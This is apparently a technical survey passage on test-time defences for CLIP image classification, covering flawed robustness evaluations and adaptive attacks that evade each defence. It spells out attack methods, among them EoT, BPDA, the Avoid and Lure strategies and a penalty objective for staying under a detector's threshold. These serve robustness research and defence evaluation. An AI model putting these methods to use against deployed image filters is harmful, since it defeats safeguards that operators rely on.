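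ReACT-CLIP's accuracy at 16/255 is 49.9 points higher than DefendCLIP's. About 30 points of that gain seem to come from the image-specific noise level and about 20 from stronger extrapolation (a larger α). DefendCLIP uses α = 1.2, and when Malik and colleagues ran ReACT-CLIP with that value, its accuracy at 16/255 was 40.2%. They, however, credit the noise level with the whole gain.

Accuracy that doesn't fall as the attack budget grows should make a reader suspicious. Every perturbation permitted at 1/255 is also permitted at 16/255, so true robust accuracy at 16/255 can't exceed that at 1/255. The measured figures of 59.83% and 58.47% show that PGD doesn't use its extra budget effectively against this defence.

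This is because the gate catches 93.2% of the attacked images at 1/255 and at least 99.7% from 4/255 upwards. A perturbation that pushes the embedding further also makes the image easier to detect. Longer attacks seem to have the same effect. On nine of the datasets, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 16/255 was 64.25%, almost equal to the clean accuracy of 64.59%, and the relative drift was somewhat larger than after ten steps. Under AutoAttack, which also did not take the defence into account, accuracy was between 57.9% and 60.8% at all four budgets.

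The gate would be much less useful as an alarm. It wrongly flags 4.6% of the clean images that CLIP classifies correctly. If one image in a thousand were attacked at 1/255, only about 2% of the flagged images would be attacked ones. This is acceptable when a flag only triggers a correction that leaves most clean answers intact, but not when the operator wants to reject or investigate flagged images.

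### Where ReACT-CLIP uses labels

The formula for σ comes from labelled images. Malik and colleagues attacked Caltech256, a dataset of everyday objects in 257 classes, at four budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. For each budget, they computed the average $r$ and searched for the noise level that gave the highest accuracy after correction. They then fitted a straight line to the four points and used it for every dataset and attack.

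A defender without labelled task data could do the same, because Caltech256 would be surrogate data for any other task. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets, so the averages in the table are slightly favourable. The overlap probably matters little, since the nine datasets used for the longer attacks don't include Caltech256 and gave similar results. On ImageNet and four of its variants, clean accuracy was 45.8%, and robust accuracy stayed between 41.3% and 43.0% at all four budgets.

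The gate's threshold and α are a greater concern. Malik and colleagues justify both with average accuracy on the 12 test datasets, which a defender without labels can't compute. Accuracy isn't very sensitive to the threshold. Between 0.6 and 0.9, clean accuracy varied by 1.6 points and robust accuracy at 1/255 by 4.4 points. The choice of α matters more, because setting it to 1.2 lowers accuracy at 16/255 by 20 points. However, a defender might find a suitable value on labelled surrogate data.

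ReACT-CLIP encodes 14 copies of each image, which can go through the encoder in a few batches. It doesn't compute gradients, whereas TTC needs them for its counterattack.

### Frequency, agreement and likelihood

Blurring an image, like adding noise to it, can expose an attack. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR) uses a low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the embeddings of clean images changed gradually as the filter became stronger, and those of images with added Gaussian noise changed in almost the same way. The embeddings of attacked images changed abruptly, even at a perturbation budget of 1/255. PGD perturbations consist mainly of fine texture, so the filter removes much of the perturbation.

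Let $x_{\text{low}}$ be the filtered image. CSR leaves an image alone if the cosine similarity between $f(x)$ and $f(x_{\text{low}})$ is at least 0.85. Otherwise it looks for a perturbation within 4/255 that maximises

$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\,\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

The first term pulls the embedding toward that of the filtered image, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes it away from its current position. The filtered image is only a guide, because it has lost details the classifier needs. CSR takes three PGD steps and keeps the best result.

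With ViT-B/16, CSR averaged 58.1% robust accuracy on 16 datasets under ten-step PGD at 1/255, and 62.9% on clean images. Classifying the filtered images directly gave 34.5% robust accuracy and 56.7% clean accuracy. The ablation supports Su and Balogh's objection to TTC. On the six datasets of general objects, pushing the embedding away without a target gave 44.7% robust accuracy, attraction alone gave 51.6%, and the two together gave 69.8%. CSR's results also depend on the encoder, averaging about 65% across the 16 datasets with the larger ViT-L/14 but only 41% with ViT-B/32.

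ATAC, the defence proposed by Su and Balogh, uses five altered copies of the image: its mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. Let $s_i$ be the shift from the original embedding to that of copy $i$, and $\bar s$ the average shift. For a clean image, they expect the five shifts to point in scattered directions. For an attacked image, each alteration undoes part of the attack, so the shifts should agree. The defence measures agreement as

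$$\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(s_i,\bar s)$$

and, if this is above 0.85, moves the embedding by seven times the average shift. (The printed formulas define the shifts with the opposite sign, which would move the embedding away from the copies. This contradicts the reasoning behind the method and is probably a mistake. The agreement score is the same either way.)

Under ten-step PGD at 4/255, ATAC with ViT-B/32 averaged 80.94% robust accuracy on 13 datasets, compared with 60.2% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to guess the country where a photograph was taken, it classified 16% of clean images correctly and 66% of attacked ones. This can happen because the attacker computed the perturbation from the true label, so a correction that strongly reverses it can reveal that label, even for images that CLIP misclassifies without an attack. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits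 a flaw in this kind of attack, and they report that it still beats earlier methods when they remove the flaw.

CSR has a milder version of the same symptom. At 1/255, its accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images for four of the 16 datasets. Malik and colleagues avoid this by attacking only images that CLIP classifies correctly, so the three defences' robust accuracies aren't comparable.

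CLIPure, as Su and Balogh describe it, works directly on the embedding. It treats an attack as noise in the embedding space and tries to remove it by moving the embedding towards more likely positions. One version estimates likelihood with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data. A simpler version uses cosine similarity. Both assume that attacked embeddings lie where those of natural images rarely do. That is plausible for an attack that only pushes the embedding away from the right class. But if an attack gave a cat picture the embedding of an ordinary dog picture, that embedding would already be likely, so the method would have no basis for changing it.

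### Are attacked images more stable or less?

The defences make different and partly contradictory assumptions about an attacked image.

| Defence | Test | Assumption about attacked images | Direction of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Weak uniform noise | The embedding moves less than a clean one | Away from the current embedding |
| ReACT-CLIP | Weak and strong Gaussian noise | Movement increases more from weak to strong noise | Towards and past the average of noisy copies |
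| CSR | Low-pass filter | The embedding moves more than a clean one | Towards the filtered image, away from the current embedding |
| ATAC | Flip and rotations | All copies shift in a similar direction | Along the average shift |
| CLIPure | Likelihood of the embedding | The embedding is unlikely | Towards more likely embeddings |

Studies disagree about whether attacked images are more sensitive to small noise than clean ones. In 2021, Wu and colleagues found that they were, and built a defence on this finding. Xing and colleagues later found the opposite for CLIP. Both findings may be right, because the earlier defence used adversarially trained classifiers, which respond to small changes very differently from CLIP. When Xing and colleagues applied that defence to ordinary CLIP, it reached only 13.81% robust accuracy at 1/255.

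For CLIP itself, the stability of an attacked image's embedding depends on the strength of the added noise. Malik and colleagues confirm that the embeddings of attacked images can move unusually little under weak noise, and on most of their datasets this movement shrank further as the attack budget grew. Under strong noise, the embeddings became less stable. Their weak noise has a standard deviation of about 5/255, roughly twice that of the uniform noise in TTC's test, so the boundary between weak and strong noise probably varies with the image and the attack.

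Clean images don't respond in proportion to the noise either. The strong probe has 2.5 times the standard deviation of the weak one, so a proportional response would give $r$ = 1.5 for every image. Yet 74% of clean images fall below a threshold of 0.35 on $r$ alone, so for most of them the weak probe already causes most of the movement. In attacked images, much of the movement appears only with the stronger noise.

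One possible explanation fits most of these findings. Weak noise may mostly cancel out, leaving the attack's many small, aligned effects intact, so the embedding stays where the attack put it. Strong noise, a blur or a rotation may disrupt that alignment, so the embedding moves part of the way back towards its original position. None of these studies tests this directly, for instance by measuring how much of the movement is towards the clean image's embedding.

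How the attacker chose the perturbation also affects the signal. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested three types of PGD attack on ImageNet at 4/255:

| Attack | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the match between image and text | 2.7% | 60.3% |
| Targets a particular wrong class | 25.4% | 46.9% |
| Moves the embedding without using a label | 10.2% | 49.7% |

CSR did best against the first attack, and TTC did worst against it. The reverse was true for the targeted attack. The attackers knew nothing about either defence, so these differences were an unintended result of the attacks' different goals. An attacker who knows the defence can search for a perturbation that produces the wrong answer without the signal that the defence relies on.

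## What do published robust accuracy figures measure?

Su and Balogh's ATAC was far more accurate on attacked Country211 photographs than on clean ones. The attack budget always allows leaving an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, and the excess must come from the way the test works. Malik and colleagues audited two similar defences, AOM and DefendCLIP, for one cause of such results, which they call label leakage.

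### Credit for answers that were wrong before the attack

Suppose plain CLIP classifies 60 of 100 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify all 100. A defence then corrects 10 of the 40 images CLIP originally got wrong, but none of the 60 it got right. The robust accuracy is 10%, although the defence hasn't protected any of CLIP's correct answers. A defence that corrected 10 of the 60 and none of the 40 would get the same score.

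As with ATAC, a correction that reverses the attack can reveal the true label of images that CLIP misclassified even before the attack. Malik and colleagues checked this by applying the correction to misclassified images without attacking them. CLIP then classified almost none of them correctly, but it classified tens of thousands correctly when the same images were attacked before the correction.

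The audit used 12 datasets with over 140,000 images, about a third of which CLIP misclassified (its clean accuracy was 66.5%). Malik and colleagues attacked all of them at four budgets, with anchor noise from 0.03 to 0.28 and an extrapolation strength α from 0 to 2.4. In the worst case, about two thirds of the misclassified images were then classified correctly.

| Budget | Highest score at α = 2.4 | Inflation at DefendCLIP's published settings |
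|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.5% | 3.7 points |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 4.5 points |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 2.3 points |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 0.5 points |

At the published settings, the inflation is small compared with DefendCLIP's real gain of 44 to 47 points at the two lower budgets. Leakage does more harm when developers use the inflated score to choose settings. That score kept rising with α, so they would always pick the strongest correction tried.

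The auditors developed a competing defence and tested only two methods, but similar symptoms appear elsewhere. BaP, the defence Wang and colleagues propose in *Backdoor as Probe*, edits one layer of the encoder so that attacked images produce a strong response there, and then corrects those images. It scored higher on attacked images than on clean ones in two cases. With ViT-B/16, it scored 22.4% on attacked aircraft images and 20.7% on clean ones. On the two-class tumour dataset, it scored 52.8% on attacked images and 48.6% on clean ones. Leakage is a likely cause, but the experiments don't test for it.

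### What the proposed protocol leaves out

Malik and colleagues propose attacking only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and passing the others to the defence unchanged. In the example, almost all of the 40 misclassified images would stay wrong, and the score would be about 0%.

This keeps robust accuracy below plain CLIP's clean accuracy, but the limit should be the defended system's own clean accuracy. Under the new protocol, AOM still scored higher on images attacked at 1/255 (55.86%) than on clean images (50.60%). On CIFAR10, the figures were 72.66% and 55.10%. In both cases, an attacker would have caused more errors by leaving the images unchanged than by running PGD.

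The protocol also never attacks images that CLIP misclassifies but the defended system classifies correctly. On EuroSAT, TTC's random noise corrects CLIP's predictions for many images, and these images would count as robust without being attacked.

A stricter rule would fix both problems by attacking every image and counting it as correct only if the defended system classifies it correctly both with and without the attack. AOM could then score at most 50.60%, and the 10 leaked images in the example would count as errors. Neither rule corrects for an attack that ignores the defence.

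### TTC on CIFAR10 in three papers

Results for one defence can differ widely even with the same scoring rule. The table shows TTC's accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR10 under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Study | Encoder | CLIP, clean | TTC, clean | TTC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 28.8 |
| Malik and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 27.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 43.3 |
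| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 88.1 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 93.4 | 94.1 | 18.4 |

In the first two rows, the figures differ by only about one point, which leakage could explain. The gap is larger on STL10, where Xing and colleagues report 76.7% and Malik and colleagues 69.3%. CLIP misclassifies only 3.6% of STL10's clean images, so leakage could add at most 3.6 points, and something else in the experiments must differ.

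The third row is about 15 points higher than the first, although Wang and colleagues say they kept TTC's original settings. TTC's threshold on τ, which measures how far noise moves the embedding, may contribute to the difference. When Xing and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.20 to 0.25, robust accuracy on CIFAR10 rose from 28.75% to 44.20%. Anything that made the measured τ a fifth smaller would have the same effect on which images TTC counterattacks.

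Preprocessing could do that, because CIFAR10 images are 32 pixels wide and CLIP needs them enlarged to 224. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing strongly affected fine-tuned encoders on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and STL10. It also matters whether the attacker changes the image before enlargement, when it has 3,072 colour values, or after, when it has 150,528. Prompt wording can't affect τ, which depends only on the image encoder. None of this fully explains why TTC raised clean accuracy in one study and lowered it in the other two.

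Comparing undefended clean accuracy would catch some of these problems early. On Stanford Cars, Wang and colleagues measured 59.9% for ViT-B/32 and Xing and colleagues measured 52.0%, a difference of about 8 points before any attack or defence. Different prompts could account for part of this difference, since Radford and colleagues gained almost 5 points on ImageNet by changing only the prompts.

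The last three rows show the effect of the encoder. TTC became less robust as the encoder grew, possibly because a threshold that suits one encoder misses attacked images on another. R-TPT's robust accuracy on CIFAR10 rose across the same encoders, from 35.1% to 69.2% to 82.1%. On this dataset, TTC would rank above R-TPT in a study that used only ViT-B/32, but 64 points below it in one that used only ViT-L/14.

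Matching figures don't always come from independent measurements either. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* and *Backdoor as Probe* both report an average of 24.5% for TTC with ViT-B/16, but the papers share several authors and probably use the same measurements.

### Attack steps, loss and budget

At 4/255, Malik and colleagues measured higher robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under ten steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, although more steps should lower accuracy or leave it unchanged. On the same nine datasets, AOM scored 61.1% under PGD and 52.2% under the shorter attack, and TTC scored 31.3% and 22.8%. As with the prompt-based defences, an attack that fits plain CLIP more closely may be easier to undo. An evaluation should therefore count an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under each of several attacks, as the full AutoAttack does.

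An attack's loss function can matter more than its number of steps. Wang and colleagues ran targeted 50-step attacks on ImageNet at 4/255. TTC kept 25.4% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but 6.8% when it used DLR loss.

The name of an attack doesn't always show exactly what was run. For TTC under "AutoAttack" at 4/255, Malik and colleagues report an average of 23.6%. Wang and colleagues ran only the targeted APGD part and report at most 0.6% for any of their four groups of datasets. The studies also differ in encoder, datasets and scoring, so the attack may not be the only reason for the gap.

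Budgets can reverse a ranking. DOC and MAC are two successors to TTC: DOC makes the counterattack's search directions more varied, and MAC guides the counterattack with several views of the image. Malik and colleagues measured these averages on 12 datasets:

| Budget | DOC | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| 4/255 | 32.4% | 33.3% |
| 8/255 | 9.8% | 19.0% |
| 16/255 | 2.1% | 8.8% |

DOC looks much better at 1/255 and much worse at 8/255. A fixed correction, such as TTC's counterattack of at most 4/255, can easily be too small for a strong attack. MAC's result at 1/255 shows that a defence can also do worse against a weaker attack. A defender who doesn't know the attack budget needs results for the same configuration at several budgets, rather than for the best configuration at each.

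### What an average hides

TTC's average of 39.17% in Xing and colleagues' experiments combines results as different as 76.70% on STL10 and 7.09% on Country211. Averages can also hide disagreement between studies. Wang and colleagues tested TTC with ViT-B/32 on the same 16 datasets and got an average of 30.9%, only 8 points lower, but their result was 27 points lower on pets and 15 points higher on CIFAR10.

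When most scores are near zero, a single dataset can dominate the average. Hedge Defense, the 2021 method by Wu and colleagues, averaged 1.19% robust accuracy across 16 datasets at 4/255. The tumour dataset contributed 0.75 percentage points of that, and the method scored 0.01% or less on nine datasets.

Small test sets add sampling error. To save computation, Malik and colleagues tested five images per class on ImageNet and its variants, so the two smallest sets had only 1,000 images each. At an accuracy of around 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points for each of these two sets and about 1 point for the average over all five sets. ReACT-CLIP's lead of 0.84 points over AOM at 1/255 could therefore be due to chance.

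The accuracy of some defences also varies between runs. Xing and colleagues ran each test-time defence three times. TTC's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.02 points. TTE, which combines predictions from nine flipped and cropped versions of an image, averaged 33.28% with a standard deviation of 3.98 points. On the pets dataset, its standard deviation was 7.30 points. A single run of TTE is therefore weak evidence for a difference of a few points.

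### Clean accuracy and time per image

Most images that a classifier receives are probably not attacked, so a small loss of clean accuracy can outweigh a large gain in robustness. If a defence loses $a$ points on clean images and gains $b$ points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of attacked images is above

$$q=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The averages that Malik and colleagues report at 1/255 give these break-even shares:

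| Defence | Points lost, clean | Points gained, attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReACT-CLIP | 1.1 | 55.1 | 2% |
| TTC | 4.0 | 29.0 | 12% |
| AOM | 15.9 | 52.5 | 23% |
| TeCoA | 23.4 | 23.0 | 50% |

AOM gains far more robustness than TTC, but it improves overall accuracy only if at least nearly a quarter of the images are attacked. The comparison is unfair to TeCoA, the only one of the four defences tested against an attacker who knew the defence. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, though an attacker is likely to aim for the more harmful ones.

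Time per image can matter as much as a point or two of accuracy. On an RTX 4090, Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 milliseconds for plain CLIP, 34 for TTC and 176 for R-TPT. BaP took 3.75 milliseconds for clean images and 57 for attacked ones. Their reported average of 31 milliseconds for BaP assumes that half the images are attacked. If only one in a thousand images were attacked, the average would be 3.8 milliseconds. But someone could slow the service about fifteenfold by sending it only attacked images.

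BaP and R-TPT differ most clearly in speed. BaP's average robust accuracy was 1.1 points higher than R-TPT's, and its clean accuracy was 2.2 points lower.

### What a figure must state

Before comparing a robust accuracy figure with another, a reader needs to know:

- the encoder and its weights, the preprocessing, the prompts and the accuracy of the undefended model on the same clean images;
- the attack's loss, steps, step size, restarts and budget, the image size at which the budget applies, and which parts of AutoAttack the test included;
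- whether the attacker computed the perturbations on the model alone or on the model with its defence;
- which images the test attacked, how many there were, and how it scored images that were wrong beforehand;
- the defence's settings, the data used to choose them, and whether they stayed the same for every dataset and budget;
- results for each dataset, with the spread over repeated runs if the defence is random;
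- clean accuracy with the defence switched on, and the time per image for clean and attacked images on named hardware.

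## Do test-time defences survive an attacker who knows them?

Most of the robust accuracies reported so far for test-time defences come from attacks on plain CLIP. The defence responds after the attacker has committed to an altered image, but without labels it can only follow a rule that its designer fixed in advance. An attacker who knows the rule can run it on their own computer, see how it responds to each candidate image, and send one that is still misclassified.

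### What the last move is worth

Let $F(x)$ be plain CLIP's answer for an image $x$, and $G(x)$ the answer of the whole system, including the defence. The system is robust on an image of class $y$ if

$$G(x+\delta)=y\quad\text{for every }\delta\text{ with }\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

A defence-unaware attack looks for errors of $F$ and gives the evaluator one perturbation per image. If $G$ classifies that altered image correctly, the evaluator still knows nothing about the other images within the budget. Suppose an attacker has only three perturbations to choose from for a picture of a cat:

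| Perturbation | Plain CLIP's loss | Plain CLIP's answer | Answer with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | dog | cat |
| B | 2.5 | dog | dog |
| C | 0.3 | cat | dog |

An attack on plain CLIP picks perturbation A, which has the highest loss. The defence corrects it, and the evaluator counts the picture as robust. An attacker who knows the defence picks B or C instead. C wouldn't have fooled plain CLIP, so the defence causes that error.

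If a defence uses no randomness and keeps no memory of earlier images, $G$ is just another classifier. It may be slower than $F$ and harder to differentiate, but it assigns each image a fixed label, and the attacker can search for its errors.

A defence can look effective without changing any predictions. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined one called Anti-adversary, which alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the class it already predicts. Apart from rare rounding effects, this leaves every prediction unchanged. Yet Anti-adversary's designers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, reduced accuracy to 66.6% with or without the defence when allowed to try 10,000 variations of each image. The defence had only made the classifier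 so confident that its scores no longer showed score-reliant attacks which changes were helping.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this kind of problem "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). A defence obfuscates gradients when it makes them unavailable, noisy or close to zero, but an attacker can still find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Their study was one of several that broke published defences with attacks tailored to each one. Evaluators still use two techniques from these studies, one for randomised defences and one for steps without a usable gradient.

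With a random defence, the gradient changes from run to run, and a step that raises the loss for one random choice may lower it for the next. The attacker therefore aims at the average. If $L_r(x)$ is the loss of the whole system when its random choices are $r$, the attacker draws $r_1,\dots,r_m$ and follows

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L_{r_i}(x)$$

Expectation over transformation (EoT) averages the attack gradient over $m$ random draws of the defence. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so 200 draws reduce it by a factor of about 14, but each attack step then requires 200 runs of the defence. An evaluator can also fix the random choices to see how much they contribute to the defence.

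Other defences contain steps such as rounding or a yes-or-no threshold, which have no useful derivative, or run so many internal steps that the gradient vanishes. Here the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to obtain the corrected image $D(x)$, but computes the gradient as if the defence had simply passed the image through unchanged:

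$$x\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(z,y)\big|_{z=D(x)}\Big)\Big)$$

This is a reasonable guess when the correction is small, as in TTC, which changes each colour value by at most 4/255. It can fail when the correction takes many steps. Croce and colleagues attacked a defence that repeatedly adjusts the image until two altered copies agree. They averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images instead of using only the last one, which pushed the whole path of corrections towards a wrong class. Robust accuracy fell to 3.7%, from the 51.0% reported by the defence's designers.

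### Nine defences tested again

That defence was one of nine that Croce and colleagues studied, all for ordinary classifiers on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The fourth column gives the same model's accuracy with the defence switched off, and the last gives how many times as long each image took with it on.

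| Defence | Claimed | Tested again | Without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the current answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Hedge Defense: attacks all classes at once | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Reversal: restores agreement between altered copies, compared with other images | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| SODEF: adds a layer meant to damp small changes | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
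| AID-purifier: makes the image look clean to a detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| ADP: removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |
| ATLD+: repairs the image with the help of a detector | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| SOAP: makes two altered copies agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the network's internal values | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |

The first five defences were added to adversarially trained models. None improved the robustness of its model, and four slightly reduced it. Measured robustness was only 5 to 13 points lower than claimed because the adversarial training still provided most of it.

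The last four defences were applied to models with little or no robustness of their own, and each lost more than half of its claimed accuracy. Undefended CLIP also lacks robustness, so these four are the better guide to what a test-time defence can do for it. One of them, ADP, still raised accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%, although ordinary adversarial training does better on CIFAR-10.

Several of the original papers considered adaptive attacks. The ADP paper reported 69.7% accuracy under an attack that combined EoT and BPDA. But ADP is differentiable, so BPDA's approximation was unnecessary, and an attack using the exact gradient with 200 draws per step halved that accuracy. The closed-loop control paper argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the defence's corrections to zero and differentiate through its optimisation. Neither is necessary,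 since a large correction can still fail and a rough gradient may be good enough. When Croce and colleagues rebuilt this defence, its accuracy was 34.5% under a defence-unaware attack, 9.5% under PGD with BPDA and 5.6% under APGD with BPDA.

They also found a problem with transferring AutoAttack images, which means computing them on the bare model and then testing the defended model on them. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the model already misclassifies it or if the attack fails, so against a robust model most of the "attacked" images are clean. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% on AutoAttack images computed on its underlying model, but 52.2% on APGD images chosen for their high loss.

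This may help explain why R-TPT, TAPT and TAME scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. Once AutoAttack has found a wrong answer, it doesn't increase the model's confidence in it, and cropping and averaging can probably correct an image more easily when it has barely crossed the decision boundary. Few images would be returned unperturbed because the attack failed, since attacks on plain CLIP rarely fail.

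### The measure that decides whether to correct

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) applies this kind of re-testing to six recent test-time defences for CLIP. It finds their robustness "substantially overestimated", because they fail under basic adaptive attacks. Each defence decides whether to keep or change CLIP's answer using a measurement that supposedly separates clean images from attacked ones, and the paper traces the failure to this shared reliance.

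The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets that measurement. It produces attacked images outside the range the defences are designed for, without computing full gradients through the defence. An attacker can also combine it with existing attacks. In experiments on 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of a variety of defences.

The description fits most of the image and embedding corrections covered earlier. TTC measures how far noise moves the embedding, ReACT-CLIP compares weak and strong noise, ATAC checks whether altered copies shift in the same direction, and BaP, the defence by Wang and colleagues, checks for a strong response in an edited layer. These defences rely on an observed difference in scores between clean images and images from standard attacks. But those attacked images are a small sample of the ones an attacker could make within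 the perturbation budget, and the attacks that made them were not designed to imitate clean images.

An attacker who knows the measurement can add it to the objective. Let $I(x)$ be the measured value and $c$ the threshold above which the defence makes a correction. The attacker can then maximise

$$L(x+\delta,y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;I(x+\delta)-c\big)$$

where $L$ is plain CLIP's loss and λ sets the penalty for being noticed. If the attack succeeds, the defence leaves the image alone and CLIP misclassifies it. The measurement is usually differentiable even when the yes-or-no decision based on it isn't.

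AutoAttack already reduces undefended CLIP to about 0.1% accuracy at 1/255, so an attacker with a budget of 4/255 should have enough room to change the answer while keeping $I$ below the threshold. A defence also has to withstand the opposite attack, in which the attacker lets it make its correction but chooses a perturbation for which that correction leads to a wrong class.

### What the defenders measured themselves

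In an appendix, Xing and colleagues write out an attack on their own defence, TTC. It maximises the loss after the counterattack, which the attacker approximates by one gradient step from a random starting point $\delta^0$:

$$L\Big(x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\big\|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\big\|_2,\;y\Big)$$

Here η is the size of that step. They say that this may break the defence, but neither the first version of the appendix nor the published one gives an accuracy for it. Their additional test attacks plain CLIP using Carlini and Wagner's loss. TTC kept 38.2% accuracy at 1/255, close to the 39.2% it kept under the usual loss. Because this test doesn't target the defence itself, it is little evidence of how TTC would perform against an attack that does.

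Su and Balogh tested two adaptive attack strategies, Avoid and Lure, on their own defence, ATAC, and on TTC. Against ATAC, Avoid raises plain CLIP's loss while making the altered copies shift in less similar directions, so that ATAC does not correct the image. Lure makes the copies shift in similar directions, which triggers the correction, and maximises the loss of the complete system.

Against TTC, the Avoid attack raises the loss and makes the embedding respond more to the counterattack, so the image no longer looks falsely stable. The Lure attack keeps the counterattack from moving the embedding. Su and Balogh credit Lure to Xing and colleagues, although the attack in the appendix has a different objective.

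The table adds RITA, the prompt-based defence that compares sets of views with sets of prompts.

| Defence | What the attacker uses | Budget | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | Avoid | 4/255 | 16.5% | 2.4% |
| TTC | Lure | 4/255 | 16.5% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | Avoid, with all settings known | 4/255 | 79.7% | 24.6% |
| ATAC | Lure, with all settings known | 4/255 | 79.7% | 7.7% |
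| RITA | Knowledge of the image alterations | 1/255 | 52.7% | 53.4% |

The figures for TTC and ATAC are averages recalculated from the results for six datasets, because the printed averages don't quite match those results. All the accuracies under adaptive attack are multiples of 1/240, so each dataset probably contributed 240 images. That is enough to show a fall from 80% to 8%, but too few to detect small differences between datasets.

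RITA's row is best read as the result of a failed attack. Croce and colleagues advise that an adaptive attack should be stronger than an ordinary one, but the adaptive attack used here was weaker than PGD even against undefended CLIP.

Attacks that tried to avoid ATAC's correction worked less well than attacks that tried to trigger it. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's two aims. Pushing an image directly away from its true class makes the altered copies shift back in the same direction, which is what ATAC detects. An attack that aims for a particular wrong class might suffer less from this conflict, since ATAC is already worse at correcting such attacks.

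*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* describes a similar conflict that could help its defence, CSR, which corrects an image when low-pass filtering changes its embedding too much. The paper measures a consistently negative cosine between the gradient that most damages CLIP's answer and the one that would confine the perturbation to low frequencies, so the two point partly against each other. Evading CSR may therefore use up part of the perturbation budget.

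But an attacker doesn't have to use low frequencies alone. They only need to make the original and the filtered image resemble the same wrong class, so that their embeddings stay close together. If CSR corrected the image anyway, it would pull the embedding towards that of a filtered image that already resembles the wrong class. Attacks on plain CLIP don't measure how much accuracy CSR would lose this way at 4/255, so that would have to be tested.

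### How well do the defenders' replies hold up?

Attackers plausibly won't know which defence a system uses when they spread images widely, but this is much less plausible when they target one service, because there are few enough published defences to try in turn. Keeping a threshold secret doesn't help much either if the attacker leaves a wide margin.

An attacker can also do better than standard PGD without knowing the defence. Su and Balogh tested ATAC against several other attacks, which they computed on plain CLIP, ignoring the defence. The table gives average accuracy on six datasets, only two of which were also in the adaptive tests.

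| Attack at 4/255 | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, away from the true class | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Moves the embedding without using a label | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targets a particular wrong class | 0.2% | 35.4% |

A targeted attack reduces ATAC's accuracy by more than half and harms plain CLIP nearly as much as the standard attack does. A defender who expects only uninformed attackers should therefore judge a defence by its lowest accuracy across several attacks. For ATAC, that is about 35% instead of 81%. This is still well above undefended CLIP, so ATAC is useful against such attackers.

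Randomness added only about two points to the Reversal defence. Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% with random choices and 56.4% with fixed ones. An attacker who can send the same image repeatedly may not need an average gradient. If a random defence corrects an attacked image nine times out of ten, ten attempts give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer. A service could limit repeated queries or store its first answer for each image, but changing one pixel would make the image new.

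Su and Balogh also cite the slowness of adaptive attacks on ATAC as an advantage. These attacks take 0.65 seconds per image, compared with 0.15 seconds or less for attacks on TTC. Even at 0.65 seconds per image, an attacker could prepare over 130,000 images a day on one graphics card.

The defence also has to run on every image, attacked or not. ATAC adds about 15 milliseconds per image, so if one image in a thousand is attacked, the defender spends 15 seconds of extra computing time for each attack. On comparable hardware, that is more than 20 times what the attacker spends.

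R-TPT would take longer to attack, because it processes 64 views and tunes a prompt. It needs about 0.18 seconds per image on a fast consumer card, and computing a gradient takes perhaps three times as long as a plain run. If the attacker takes ten steps and averages 20 draws at each, the attack would take just under two minutes per image. This might deter someone who wants to alter a million pictures, but not someone who needs to get one picture past a filter. The attacker could also save time by using fewer views, just as Croce and colleagues attacked Hedge Defense with 5 internal steps instead of its usual 20.

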